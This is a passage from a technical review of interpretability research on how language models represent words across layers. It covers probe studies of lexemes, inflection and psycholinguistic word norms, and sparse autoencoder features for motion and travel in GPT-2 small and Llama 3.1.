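| Qwen2.5 7B | Lexeme | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
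| Llama 3.1 8B | Lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 small | Inflection | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

Li and Subramani summarise the lexeme results as a decline with depth, which describes BERT and GPT-2 well but Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 less well. In Gemma 2, the score drops and then partly recovers. In Llama 3.1, it falls by 7 points in the first quarter of the layers, rises slightly through the middle layers and falls by almost 7 points again in the last quarter. In Llama's final layer, the probe still identifies the right lexeme out of thousands for three quarters of the words, so information about word identity is clearly still present.

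The probe identifies words more accurately from the larger decoders' vectors, but those vectors are also longer, which helps the probe fit any set of labels. Llama 3.1 has 4,096 numbers per vector, while GPT-2 small has 768. In the last layer, the probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels was 63% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for GPT-2 small.

Li and Subramani also trained a small neural network as a non-linear probe. It often did better than the linear probe, for example by 15 points halfway through GPT-2 small, and they infer that word identity is encoded less linearly in deeper layers. But in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the network scored only 7.5%, compared with 53% for the linear probe. The network has to distinguish thousands of lexemes using only 64 hidden units, so its failures may have little to do with the language model.

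### Why selectivity is hard to read here

Li and Subramani describe the selectivity of the lexeme probes as close to zero and conclude that surface correlations account for most of the high accuracy in early layers. However, the control task gives each word form an arbitrary label, which a probe can predict only if it can identify the form. The real task also mostly requires identifying the form. At the input to Llama 3.1, the probe scored 86.4% on real lexemes and 86.7% on arbitrary labels, as one would expect if the vectors identify word forms equally well in both tasks.

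Selectivity can still show whether different forms of a word share something. In English it rises to between 10 and 19 points in the middle layers of most models, which suggests that "walk" and "walked" have more in common there than two arbitrary forms do. Because Chinese words rarely change form, real and arbitrary labels divide them in nearly the same way, and selectivity stays at about zero across the layers.

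Inflection has much higher selectivity, usually between 40 and 60 points in the layers after the input. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep this information because it constrains the words that follow. After "she walks", for example, a later verb is likely to be in the present tense too. They acknowledge that the result may instead reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since choosing among eight inflections is far easier than choosing among thousands of lexemes. Singular nouns alone make up 36% of the English words. The flat curve for inflection and the falling one for lexemes therefore don't prove that a model gives up information about lexemes to keep information about inflection.

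Li and Subramani probed versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B saved during training. Accuracy on inflection was high almost from the start and stayed high, but accuracy on lexemes fell as training went on, even though the task and the number of labels did not change. This fits the view that a model's representations move away from the identity of the current word as the model gets better at predicting the next one.

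### Languages, rare words and word pieces

The probes identify frequent words more accurately, and most of their errors are on rare words. A probe needs examples of a lexeme to learn to identify it, so this difference partly reflects the probe's training rather than the model's. The linear probe also identified verbs more accurately than nouns in every English model, perhaps because common verbs recur more often.

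The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Li and Subramani report the sharpest decline in Turkish, with the linear probe's lexeme accuracy dropping from 0.95 to 0.25. But in their model-by-model results, the linear probe's last-layer accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.80 for all six models they tested on Turkish, and only the non-linear probe came near 0.25.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the linear probe identified only 32% of Russian lexemes at the input but 90% a quarter of the way through the model's layers. In a small model trained only on Russian, it identified 90% at the input. Qwen probably starts lower because its vocabulary splits many Russian words into pieces. The lookup table has a vector for the last piece of such a word but none for the whole word, so attention has to combine the pieces before the probe can identify the lexeme.

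Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found that at the last token of a name or a word split into several tokens, information about the current and previous tokens disappears rapidly in the early layers. They treat this as a sign that the model has combined the tokens into a single unit. If so, at the end of a rare motion verb like "skedaddle", the model can lose information about the last token while its representation of the whole word becomes clearer.

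### Identity, sense and category can peak at different depths

The verb "ran" has different senses in "On the track she ran" and "At the firm she ran". If "ran" is a single token, the lookup table is enough to identify the word and distinguish it from "jogged" or "owned". The model can distinguish the two senses of "ran" only after attention has brought in "track" or "firm".

Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, base a test on this contrast. They collect uses of one word from Wikipedia articles in different fields, such as "current" in physics, economics and geography, and measure how far the vectors separate by field at each layer. Because the word is the same throughout, any separation must come from its context, but not necessarily from its sense. A word like "year", which keeps its sense across fields, would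 make a good control, since its vectors might also separate between physics and economics because the surrounding topics differ.

To treat "ran" as a motion verb, a model has to represent it as having something in common with "crawled" and "arrived". The input embedding table may already group these verbs, since they occur in similar texts, but it would also include the "ran" of "At the firm she ran", which means "managed". The model needs context to exclude that use. A category that depends only on the word could therefore be readable at the input, but one that depends on the word's sense could emerge only after the model uses context.

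Shared form can also drown out shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the activations of neurons in the MLPs of nine models. On average, the same word in two different senses produced more overlap than two different words with the same meaning. They express the excess as a share of the full range of overlap:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

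In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the lowest layer to 0.29 in the highest, so word form mattered less with depth but always mattered more than meaning. By this measure, "run a mile" would tend to resemble "run a company" more than "jog a mile". "Run" and "crawl" are not synonyms, so what they share as motion verbs is probably even harder to find by comparing whole sets of activations. A probe has an advantage because it can ignore the differences between verbs.

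The claim that lexical meaning is in the early layers is ambiguous. Vulić and colleagues measured knowledge of a word averaged over its uses and found it most accessible in layers 1 to 5 of BERT's twelve. Liu and colleagues used cosine similarity to detect a word's sense in a single use, and this worked best about a quarter to a third of the way through Llama 2. Neither finding shows which layers represent categories such as motion, or graded properties such as how concrete people judge a word to be. Late layers are also harder to interpret, because a feature that fires on "walked" near the output may promote "home" or "to" as the next word rather than mark "walked" as a verb of motion.

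## The depth of 58 word norms in ten models

Many properties of words come in degrees, unlike whether a verb fits a sentence frame. People rate some words as more concrete or more pleasant than others, and they recognise some faster. Psychologists record such properties as word norms, which are values for each word taken from human ratings, reaction times or corpus counts. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained probes to predict 58 of these norms from the vectors at every layer of ten models.

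The norms come from psychNorms, a collection that accompanies *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (2024). Tikhomirova and Wulff sort them into 17 categories. Some norms describe how a word is used, such as how often it occurs and in how many different texts. Others measure how quickly and accurately people recognise or pronounce a word. A third group describes how people experience a word, such as how pleasant they find it (valence) or how strongly they associate it with taste. The probes used 9,966 words, chosen so that as many as possible had values for as many of the 58 norms as possible. A difference between two norms is therefore unlikely to come from a difference in vocabulary.

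Five of the models are encoders (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3) with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. The other five are decoders (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral 24B, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS 20B) with 24 to 64 layers and up to 5,376 numbers per vector.

### Motor norms and motion

None of the 58 norms measures motion. The closest are seven that Tikhomirova and Wulff call motor norms, which concern bodily action. Six come from *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019). For five of these, people rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience a word by performing an action with the foot and leg, the hand and arm, the head, the mouth and throat, or the torso, each on a separate scale. The sixth covers sensations inside the body, which Lynott and colleagues treat as a kind of perception. The seventh norm is body–object interaction, which *The Italian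 Sensorimotor Norms* defines as the degree to which a person could physically interact with whatever the word refers to.

A word can score high on these scales without describing motion. Lynott and colleagues gave their raters "listen" as an example of strong action with one part of the body, "driving" as strong action with several, and "tourism" as medium action with several. Listening involves no change of place, and "tourism" is related to travel as a topic. The foot and leg scale seems closest to walking and running, but it is the dominant scale for "sandal" as well as "kick". Conversely, "flow" and "drift" could be good motion verbs and still get low motor ratings, because rivers flow and smoke drifts without anyone moving a part of their body.

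According to *The Italian Sensorimotor Norms*, Amsel and colleagues asked people to rate motion directly, as a sensory property alongside colour and sound, and used graspability as their motor property. The motor norms in the layer study cover only moving one's own body, which is a different experience from seeing something move.

The choice of words also affects the scores. Only 22% of the 9,966 words are verbs, while 52% are nouns, so a probe can score well on the foot and leg scale by separating "sandal" from "theorem", even if it can't separate "walk" from "mumble".

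### Three vectors for the same word

A norm has one value per word, but a language model computes a new vector for each occurrence. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore compared three ways of getting a single vector for a word w at a given layer, where h is the model's vector at that word:

alone: e(w) = h(w with no other text)

fixed question: e(w) = h(w in "What is the meaning of the word w?")

average: e(w) = (1/50) Σ h(w in sentence i), for i from 1 to 50

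The 50 sentences are a random sample from a large collection of web text. If a model splits a word into several tokens, the method averages their vectors.

The fixed question adds no information about any particular word, because in a decoder the only context available to the vector at "crawl" is "What is the meaning of the word", which is the same for every word. The 50 sentences do add information, since "crawl" may often follow words like "baby". Averaging over the sentences weakens what is peculiar to one and keeps what they share. It also blends a word's senses, which suits these norms fairly well because the Lancaster raters also saw each word without a sentence to fix its sense.

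The two methods that use context raised median selectivity, the study's main score, by 0.112 over words alone, and they improved it for all 58 norms. The 50 sentences did somewhat better than the question, but Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest the question for large studies because it needs only one short input per word.

They conclude that a linear probe can recover these properties only after the model has processed the word in context. However, their first-layer results suggest that part of the gain has another cause. In BERT, BGE-M3, DeBERTa and Jina, first-layer selectivity was nearly the same whether the word stood alone or in sentences. In RoBERTa it was 0.32 alone and 0.61 in sentences, and in the five decoders the gap was between 0.12 and 0.27. Context has had little opportunity to affect a word's representation by the first layer. But RoBERTa and these decoders generally tokenize a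 word differently depending on whether a space precedes it. A word entered alone may lack the space and be split into unusual pieces, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Ridge regression and shuffled ratings

The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words at a time, trained a probe on 3,200 of them and tested it on the other 800. The penalty limits memorising, which is a particular risk here because the longest vectors have over 5,000 numbers, more than the number of training words.

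The score on the test words is R², which compares the errors of the predictions ŷ with the errors from guessing the average rating ȳ every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores about 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Tikhomirova and Wulff repeated the procedure on ten random samples and averaged the resulting 50 scores for each norm, model, layer and type of vector.

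For the control task, they shuffled the ratings among the words and trained the same kind of probe again. With "obs" for the real ratings and "rand" for the shuffled ones, selectivity is then:

R²_sel = R²_obs − R²_rand

Because the test words never appear in the training data, memorising shuffled ratings produces bad predictions and cannot raise the control score. The control scores were therefore negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, and subtracting them from the real scores raised the selectivity. Suppose two layers both have an R² of 0.50 on the real ratings. If their control scores are −0.10 and −0.30, their selectivities are 0.60 and 0.80. The second layer gets the higher selectivity because its probe fitted more of the noise in the shuffled ratings.

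A reasonable defence of the subtraction is that fitting noise probably also lowers the score on the real ratings, so adding back an estimate of that loss could make layers more comparable. But the loss may differ between real and shuffled ratings. The correction also depends mainly on the layer rather than the norm, since shuffled ratings have no connection to the words, so subtracting the control score adds a similar curve to the profiles of all 58 norms in a model. Results about depth are therefore worth checking against plain R², and some of the study's results do not hold for it.

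### The centre of mass

To compare 58 profiles across ten models, Tikhomirova and Wulff reduce each profile to one number, the centre of mass. They subtract the selectivity of the worst layer from that of every layer, which leaves a difference Δ_ℓ for layer ℓ. The centre is the average relative depth of the L layers, weighted by these differences:

COM = Σ (ℓ / L) Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

In a model with four layers, the relative depths are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Three invented profiles give these centres:

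| Selectivity, layers 1 to 4 | Difference from the worst layer | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 | 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.425 / 0.60 = 0.71 |
| 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.39 | 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.0925 / 0.12 = 0.77 |
| 0.39, 0.40, 0.38, 0.35 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0 | 0.0575 / 0.12 = 0.48 |

The first norm is four times as easy to read in layer 3 as in layer 1, so its centre reflects a real difference between layers. The second norm has a deeper centre, even though its layers barely differ. Reversing its profile moves the centre to 0.48 but changes selectivity by at most 0.04 at any layer. Subtracting the worst layer's score removes the part that all layers share, so small differences between layers affect the centre as much as large ones.

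Real profiles are often closer to the second kind. With context, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its peak through much of each network. Averaged over the norms, Gemma's selectivity with the 50-sentence vectors was 0.72 in the first layer, 0.75 at its peak and 0.69 in the last layer. For words alone, the figures were 0.46, 0.67 and 0.52. Qwen3 had a clearer peak even with the 50 sentences, rising from 0.60 to 0.73 and falling back to 0.63. The centre of mass is therefore a better guide to where a norm is easiest to read in Qwen3 than in Gemma.

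### The last layers

No norm's selectivity peaked in the final layer of any model. In the decoders, only 0.86% of the peaks fell in the last fifth of the layers, compared with the 20% expected if every layer were equally likely. Using plain R² instead of selectivity gives almost the same figure, 0.52%.

The results for encoders are less clear. The last fifth of their layers contained 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.66% by plain R², which is more than chance would predict. So the advice not to rely on late layers has much firmer support for decoders, whose late layers prepare the prediction of the next word.

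The loss of selectivity in late layers is also moderate. On average, selectivity in the last fifth of layers was 0.07 below the best layer in decoders and 0.054 below it in encoders. Tikhomirova and Wulff describe this drop as information becoming harder for a linear probe to access, rather than being lost.

### From frequency to feeling

The study's main claim about depth is that models share an order. Norms for frequency and usage have the shallowest centres, and norms for experience and emotion tend to have deeper ones. The table ranks 13 of the 17 categories by average depth across the ten models, with 1 as the shallowest:

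| Category | Word alone | Fixed question | Average of 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variety of contexts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Recognising the written word | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Familiarity | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Concreteness | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Social relevance | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Motor | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Arousal | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| Sensory | 13 | 13 | 14 |
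| Valence | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Dominance (feeling in control) | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Judging whether a word is abstract | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The order of the categories is stable at both ends but not in the middle. With words alone, familiarity is almost the deepest category and concreteness is one of the shallowest, which doesn't fit well with a progression from usage to experience. The progression is much clearer with context. The deepest category is how quickly and accurately people decide whether a word is concrete or abstract. Words near either extreme are probably easy to judge and words in between hard, so a linear probe can't predict this speed and accuracy from concreteness alone.

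The motor norms move from eighth place to tenth to twelfth as the vectors include more context. Among the 58 individual norms, ordered from shallowest to deepest, the foot and leg scale is 43rd with the fixed question and 52nd with the 50 sentences. Body–object interaction is much shallower, at 23rd and 37th, so motor norms differ in depth even within one method.

Small differences in rank mean little, because two measurements of the same property can rank far apart. With the 50-sentence vectors, two sets of dominance ratings from different studies rank 44th and 54th. With the fixed question, two experiments on how accurately people recognise spoken words rank 29th and 53rd. The five places between the foot and leg scale and the hand and arm scale are therefore weak evidence that the two differ in depth.

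### How far the models agree

Tikhomirova and Wulff used Spearman's ρ to measure how closely each pair of models agreed on the depths of the 58 norms. It compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With the 50-sentence vectors, ρ ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 between two encoders, from 0.58 to 0.94 between two decoders, and from 0.23 to 0.79 between an encoder and a decoder. According to the study's text, every pair is above 0.30, but its chart shows DeBERTa at 0.23 with Mistral and 0.24 with Qwen3.

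Frequency and variety of contexts account for 16 of the 58 norms. Many of these are near duplicates, such as word counts from different collections of text, and they cluster at shallow depths, which raises the correlations between models. Tikhomirova and Wulff repeated the analysis without these 16 norms and describe the agreement as robust. That is fair for most pairs of models. For example, the correlation between Phi-4 and Qwen3 stays at 0.94, and the one between BERT and Qwen3 drops only from 0.53 to 0.43. But GPT-OSS's correlation with every encoder falls to 0.21 or less, and DeBERTa's correlations with the decoders fall to between −0.19 and 0.04, which means that DeBERTa and the decoders have essentially no agreement on the order of the remaining norms.

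With plain R² and all 58 norms included, DeBERTa's order correlates negatively with that of every other model, down to −0.65 with Phi-4, and GPT-OSS's order correlates negatively with those of all five encoders. Some of this may be noise, because tiny differences determine the centre of a flat profile. Even so, an order that all ten models share should not depend this much on whether one subtracts the score for shuffled ratings. Gemma, Phi-4 and Qwen3 agree closely on either measure, so the evidence for a common order is strongest for those three decoders and weak for the ten models as a group.

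### What a deep centre leaves open

A property with a deep centre of mass can still be present in the early layers. The strongest evidence comes from word vectors that involve no layers or context. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) used such vectors to predict the Lancaster ratings for six kinds of perception, and its predictions were far better than guessing the average. Even taste and smell, which are among the deepest norms in the layer study, were predictable. Their errors were the smallest, partly because their ratings vary least from word to word in the Lancaster data.

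The depth measured for concreteness depends heavily on the test. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) examined nouns from 25,000 Wikipedia sentences in four decoders. Without context, the nouns' vectors correlated strongly with concreteness at every layer. In context, the correlation was highest in the early layers, declined, and rose again near the end. The centre of mass of the in-context profile would fall somewhere in the middle layers, where the correlation is weakest.

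The fineness of the distinction also matters. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* reports that linear probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models separate very abstract from very concrete words in shallow layers, but that finer distinctions are harder. A motion probe could likewise separate "crawl" from "believe" in early layers and "crawl" from "scribble" only in later ones.

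For motion, the study suggests that in decoders, with vectors taken from real sentences, a property related to bodily action is probably easiest to read somewhat deeper than word frequency is, but before the last fifth of the layers. It doesn't support naming a particular layer. The motor norms also correlate with other norms, and Tikhomirova and Wulff did not separate their effects, so a probe for the foot and leg scale may partly rely on how concrete or familiar a word is.

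The probes also do not show that a model uses the information they detect. A direct comparison would ask models to rate the words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) did this for 13 norms from two collections, including the Lancaster ratings of perception. It left out the body-part ratings because the instructions for human raters contained pictures of the body, which most of the models could not process.

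## Motion and travel features in GPT-2 small, layer by layer

None of the 58 word norms measures motion, but a sparse autoencoder may still have learned a feature for it. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for each feature in many open sets of autoencoders, including a set that covers every layer of GPT-2 small. Searching its labels for "movement" or "travel" finds candidates in almost every layer. From earlier to later layers, these features seem to shift from representing the word itself, to the topic of travel, to the words that are likely to come next.

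### What a feature page contains

Joseph Bloom trained the autoencoders separately, each on 300 million tokens of web text, and described them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Each has 24,576 features, or 32 for every number in the model's vectors. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls them the de facto reference release for GPT-2 small.

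Each autoencoder reads the residual stream just before one of the model's blocks, so layer 0 is the input to the first block and layer 9 is the vector after nine blocks. A thirteenth autoencoder, which Neuronpedia numbers 12, reads the final output.

A feature's page gives its activation density, one or more automatic labels and its top logits. The labels come from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which receive the activation on each token as well as the text. The top logits come from the feature's direction d_i alone:

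effect on token t = u_t · d_i

Here u_t is the vector that GPT-2 uses to score token t as the next token. The calculation projects the feature's direction onto the vocabulary, skipping the layers in between. A feature's label describes the text on which it fires, while its top logits are the tokens whose next-token scores its direction raises most. The two can differ, since a feature that fires on "motion" may well raise the score of "sickness".

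The table shortens the labels and gives three of each feature's ten top logits. Some of these are only pieces of words, like "itiner".

| Layer | Feature | Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label by GPT-4o mini | Top logits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | #632 | verbs of physical movement | the word "moving" | moving, shifting, migrating | 0.020% |
| 0 | #4604 | physical movement or travel | "traveled" and its variations | traveled, toured, sailed | 0.011% |
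| 1 | #11808 | verbs of movement | the verb "ran" | Runner, RUN, running | 0.015% |
| 2 | #20215 | the word "motion" | the word "motion" | motion, sickness, blur | 0.012% |
| 3 | #2536 | travelling to different locations | travel-related phrases | Disneyland, airplanes, destinations | 0.342% |
| 5 | #280 | travel or journeys | travel or trips | trip, trips, itiner | 0.017% |
| 5 | #5169 | verbs of movement and direction | active verbs of movement or action | ashore, into, through | 0.160% |
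| 6 | #12949 | walking or moving around without a direction | movement and freedom | lust, roam, Rover | 0.059% |
| 7 | #21997 | verbs of movement or progression | movement through space or time | obscurity, hither, onto | 0.308% |
| 8 | #17217 | movement or journey | direction or destination | town, groceries, shopping | 0.188% |
| 9 | #13451 | movement through physical spaces | moving through various environments | mountainous, northern, forests | 0.246% |
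| 10 | #4284 | transportation and movement between locations | movement or travel between locations | school, work, concerts | 0.291% |
| 11 | #2502 | movements that involve travelling | verbs of motion or travel | faster, slower, smoother | 0.230% |
| Output | #15125 | movement and location | verbs of movement or action | downstairs, upstairs, into | 0.150% |

### From the word to what follows it

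In layers 0 to 2, the tokens with the highest logits are mostly forms of a single word, such as "moving" or "traveled". At layer 3, they include "Disneyland" and "airplanes", which relate to travel more broadly. From layer 7 onwards, most of them could continue a sentence about motion, as in "walk downstairs", "run faster" and "go to school". This fits the view that a decoder's late layers prepare its next-word prediction.

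The late features may fire on prepositions rather than verbs. "Mountainous" and "northern" are more likely to come after "through the" than directly after "travelled", and "school" and "concerts" are more likely to come after "to". Feature #20845 at layer 7 promotes destinations, both literal ("Naples", "town") and figurative ("retirement", "extinction"). Another feature, at layer 10, promotes "country", "province" and "town", which could complete a phrase like "from one country to another". If these features do fire on prepositions, part of the drift comes from comparing different words rather than the same verb at different layers.

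The drift starts where it does because layer 0 features have no access to context. Feature #632 must therefore have the same activation on "moving" in "a moving van" and "a moving speech". GPT-3.5's label for it, verbs of physical movement, cannot be accurate because the feature cannot distinguish these uses. Running all 50,257 entries of GPT-2's vocabulary through the encoder would describe a layer 0 feature almost completely, without any text. From layer 1 onwards, features can depend on context. According to GPT-4o mini, feature #14279 at layer 3 fires on "run" in contexts of movement or sport. If that label is right, the feature does not fire on "run a company".

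The top logits at layer 0 should also be read differently from those at later layers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input vectors and to score next tokens, so a direction that resembles the input vector of "moving" raises the score of "moving", even though the word rarely follows itself in English. This also explains why the top logits are so high at layer 0. They are 3.32 for #632 and 3.79 for #4604, while no later feature in the table exceeds 1.33.

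At layer 0, the top logits are best read as a list of neighbours in the lookup table. The neighbours of "moving" include "shifting", "migrating" and "rotating", and the neighbours of "traveled" include "toured", "visited" and "sailed". GPT-2 evidently places some motion verbs near each other before it uses any context. But the words in each list also share a grammatical ending, and the link between "visited" and "traveled" may be travel rather than motion.

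### How well the drift holds up

Several features don't fit the pattern. At layer 5, #5169 already favours "ashore", "into" and "through", much like #15125 at the final output. At layer 2, #20215 favours "sickness" and "blur", which follow "motion" in common phrases. A travel feature at layer 10 still favours "travel" and "destinations", alongside "expenses" and "arrangements".

Larger models can also have features for single words at late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, feature #28181 at layer 23, three quarters of the way through the model, is labelled "references to 'motion' in various contexts". It makes "picture", "sickness" and "less" (as in "motionless") more likely to come next. Its density is 0.012%, the same as that of the "motion" feature at layer 2 of GPT-2, which is plausible if both fire mainly on that word. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine whether a feature responds mainly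 to one word.

The selection of features is a bigger problem than the exceptions. Bloom's 13 autoencoders have 319,488 features in total, and a label search finds only those that a labelling model described in the right terms. Because the table includes only one or two features per layer, the choice of features can greatly affect how much drift appears. For example, a sequence from #20215 at layer 2 through #5169 at layer 5 to the travel feature at layer 10 would show hardly any drift. The table also omits the text on which the features fire, so readers can't use it to check the labels.

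Following one verb across layers is a fairer test. Feature #20132 at layer 2 is labelled "occurrences of the verb 'walk'", and feature #10753, from a separate autoencoder that Bloom trained at layer 8, is labelled as relating to physical movement, particularly walking. The ten tokens that each direction lowers most include four in common: "encies", "afort", "illian" and "cffff". Some word fragments recur in the lists of many features, but this much overlap still suggests that the two directions are closely related. Six of the top logits at layer 2 are forms of "walk", whereas the layer 8 list has none and includes "through", "upright", "away" and "uphill". The shift towards words that come after the verb therefore seems real for walking, although this is only one verb.

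*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides broader evidence that does not depend on searching labels. Liu and Han used independent component analysis, an older method that finds at most as many directions as a vector has numbers. For each layer of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, they collected a million vectors, scaled them to the same length and removed the correlations between dimensions. They then rotated the axes until the values along each one were as far as possible from a bell curve. The idea is that an interpretable direction should respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest, which gives a distribution very unlike a bell curve.

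Liu and Han measured how much text each direction needs to activate. In shallow layers a single token was often enough, while deeper directions depended on more context. This supports the first half of the drift, from single words to their surroundings. It doesn't test the second half, because a direction can depend on a whole paragraph without making particular next words more likely.

Density rises with depth for the motion features in the table, but it also rises for features in general, which weakens the evidence that motion features become broader in later layers. The two layer 0 features in the table fire on 0.011% and 0.020% of tokens, and most of the later ones fire on more than 0.1%. Bloom reports an average of 12 active features per token at layer 0 and 71 at layer 9, which implies that the average density of all features rises from 0.05% to 0.29%.

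Part of this general rise comes from how the autoencoders were trained. The reconstruction error grows with the square of the vectors' length, while the penalty on activations grows only in proportion to it. GPT-2's vectors get longer with depth, but Bloom used the same penalty weight at every layer, so the penalty did less to keep features rare in the later layers. A motion feature at layer 10 may be broad partly because of this choice.

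### When labels mislead

If #632 is a feature for verbs of physical movement, as one label has it, it is a candidate for the motion category, but the other label, "moving", would limit it to one form of one verb. The second label fits the density better, because 0.020% is one token in 5,000, which is far too rare for a class that includes "go" and "come". For #632, #4604 and #11808, GPT-3.5's label describes a category and GPT-4o mini's describes a word, so someone who searched only GPT-3.5's labels could mistake single-word features for category features.

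The same happens with travel. GPT-3.5's labels for features #21704 (layer 0), #604 (layer 2) and #280 (layer 5) all mention "travel or journeys". But GPT-4 Turbo labelled #604 as the word "trip", and #280 favours "trip" and "trips". For #219, also at layer 2, GPT-3.5's label mentions "personal or metaphorical journeys", while GPT-4 Turbo's names only the word "journey".

Some labels are wrong about a feature's subject. One layer 10 feature has two labels, one about movement from one place to another, often by some means of transport, and the other about the prefix "en-". The feature makes the model more likely to predict "viron", "igma", "masse" and "route", which complete "environ", "enigma", "en masse" and "en route". It most likely fires on "en", and the passages behind the first label may have contained many instances of "en route".

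Feature #7007 at layer 9 has one label about travel and destinations, and another about "to" followed by verbs of movement or action. Neither label covers purpose, but the feature makes "celebrate", "discuss" and "testify" more likely as the next word, so it probably fires where a sentence is about to give the purpose of a trip, as in "She flew to Washington to testify".

GPT-4o mini labelled feature #6032 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as verbs and phrases "indicating motion or change". Its top logit by a wide margin is "alike", followed by "respectively". Both words tend to come after pairs, as in "young and old alike". If the feature fires on the second half of a pair, including pairs like "coming and going", that could explain both the label and the logits. Checking its activation on "rich and poor" would test this.

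Top logits can also make a vague label more precise. GPT-4o mini described #12949 as a feature for movement and freedom, but the feature raises the logit of "lust" far more than that of any other token. It may therefore be a feature for "wander", whose most distinctive continuation is "lust", as in "wanderlust".

Another useful check on a feature's label is its density, the share of tokens on which it fires. A feature from a different autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 small has a label about verbs of "physical movement or relocation". The words it favours, such as "forward", "toward" and "away", fit that label, but it fires on 7.4% of tokens. Movement verbs are much rarer than that, so most of the tokens it fires on must be something else. Bloom warns that the examples with the highest activations, which feature pages rely on, can be very misleading.

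### Feature splitting

The number of motion features in a layer also depends on the size of the autoencoder. Bloom trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same layer 8 vectors. GPT-3.5 generated the labels in this table.

| Features in the dictionary | Feature | Label | Top logits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | #320 | motion or directional movement | overboard, viral, bankrupt | 2.193% |
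| 1,536 | #302 | trips, tours, visits and delegations | itiner, abroad, Tours | 2.323% |
| 3,072 | #2419 | travel-related terms | itiner, Tours, abroad | 0.888% |
| 24,576 | #10753 | physical movement, particularly walking | through, upright, away | 0.027% |
| 24,576 | #9089 | physical movement and actions | gazed, approached, waited | 0.080% |

Each feature in a small dictionary has to cover a lot of text. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature may break up into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting.

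The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features that combine motion with a specific verb. Suppose the vector for "walked" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for motion and one for walking. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature that points along the sum reconstructs the vector equally well with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. If the dictionary is large enough to hold a combined feature for every motion verb, training can produce those instead of a general motion feature, even if the model uses a shared motion direction. The absence of a motion feature from a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such category.

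The two travel features look like a real case of splitting. #302 and #2419 share five of their top ten logits and three of the ten tokens they lower most, while the density falls from 2.3% to 0.9%. The larger dictionary seems to have kept the core of the travel feature and moved some of its other uses elsewhere.

The evidence is less clear for motion. The top logits of feature #320 are nearly all continuations of "go", either as the next word, as in "go overboard", "go viral" and "go bankrupt", or as the rest of a longer word, such as "verning" in "governing" and "ggle" in "goggle". The feature therefore seems most closely tied to "go", often in senses unrelated to motion, but it fires on one token in 46, so it must also respond to many other tokens. Feature #9089 promotes "waited", "stared" and "stood" as well as "walked", which suggests storytelling more than movement.

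Showing that #320 splits into #10753 and others would require comparing the features' directions or checking whether the narrow features fire on a subset of the tokens that #320 fires on. Both are feasible because all these autoencoders take the same vectors as input.

### Whether one feature persists across layers

Comparing features from different layers is harder, because each autoencoder learned its own directions from a different layer's vectors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) illustrates this by applying an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small to other layers. The autoencoder left 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 30% at layer 7, 77% at layer 4 and 138% at layer 10. A figure above 100% means the reconstructions were less accurate than replacing every vector with the average one. One feature that fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 fired on 84–99%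 at layer 10.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched features by their activations instead. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and, using Bloom's autoencoders, correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the next layer. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this strict standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites other work in which most features stay relatively unchanged, so the share that persists probably depends heavily on how researchers define a match.

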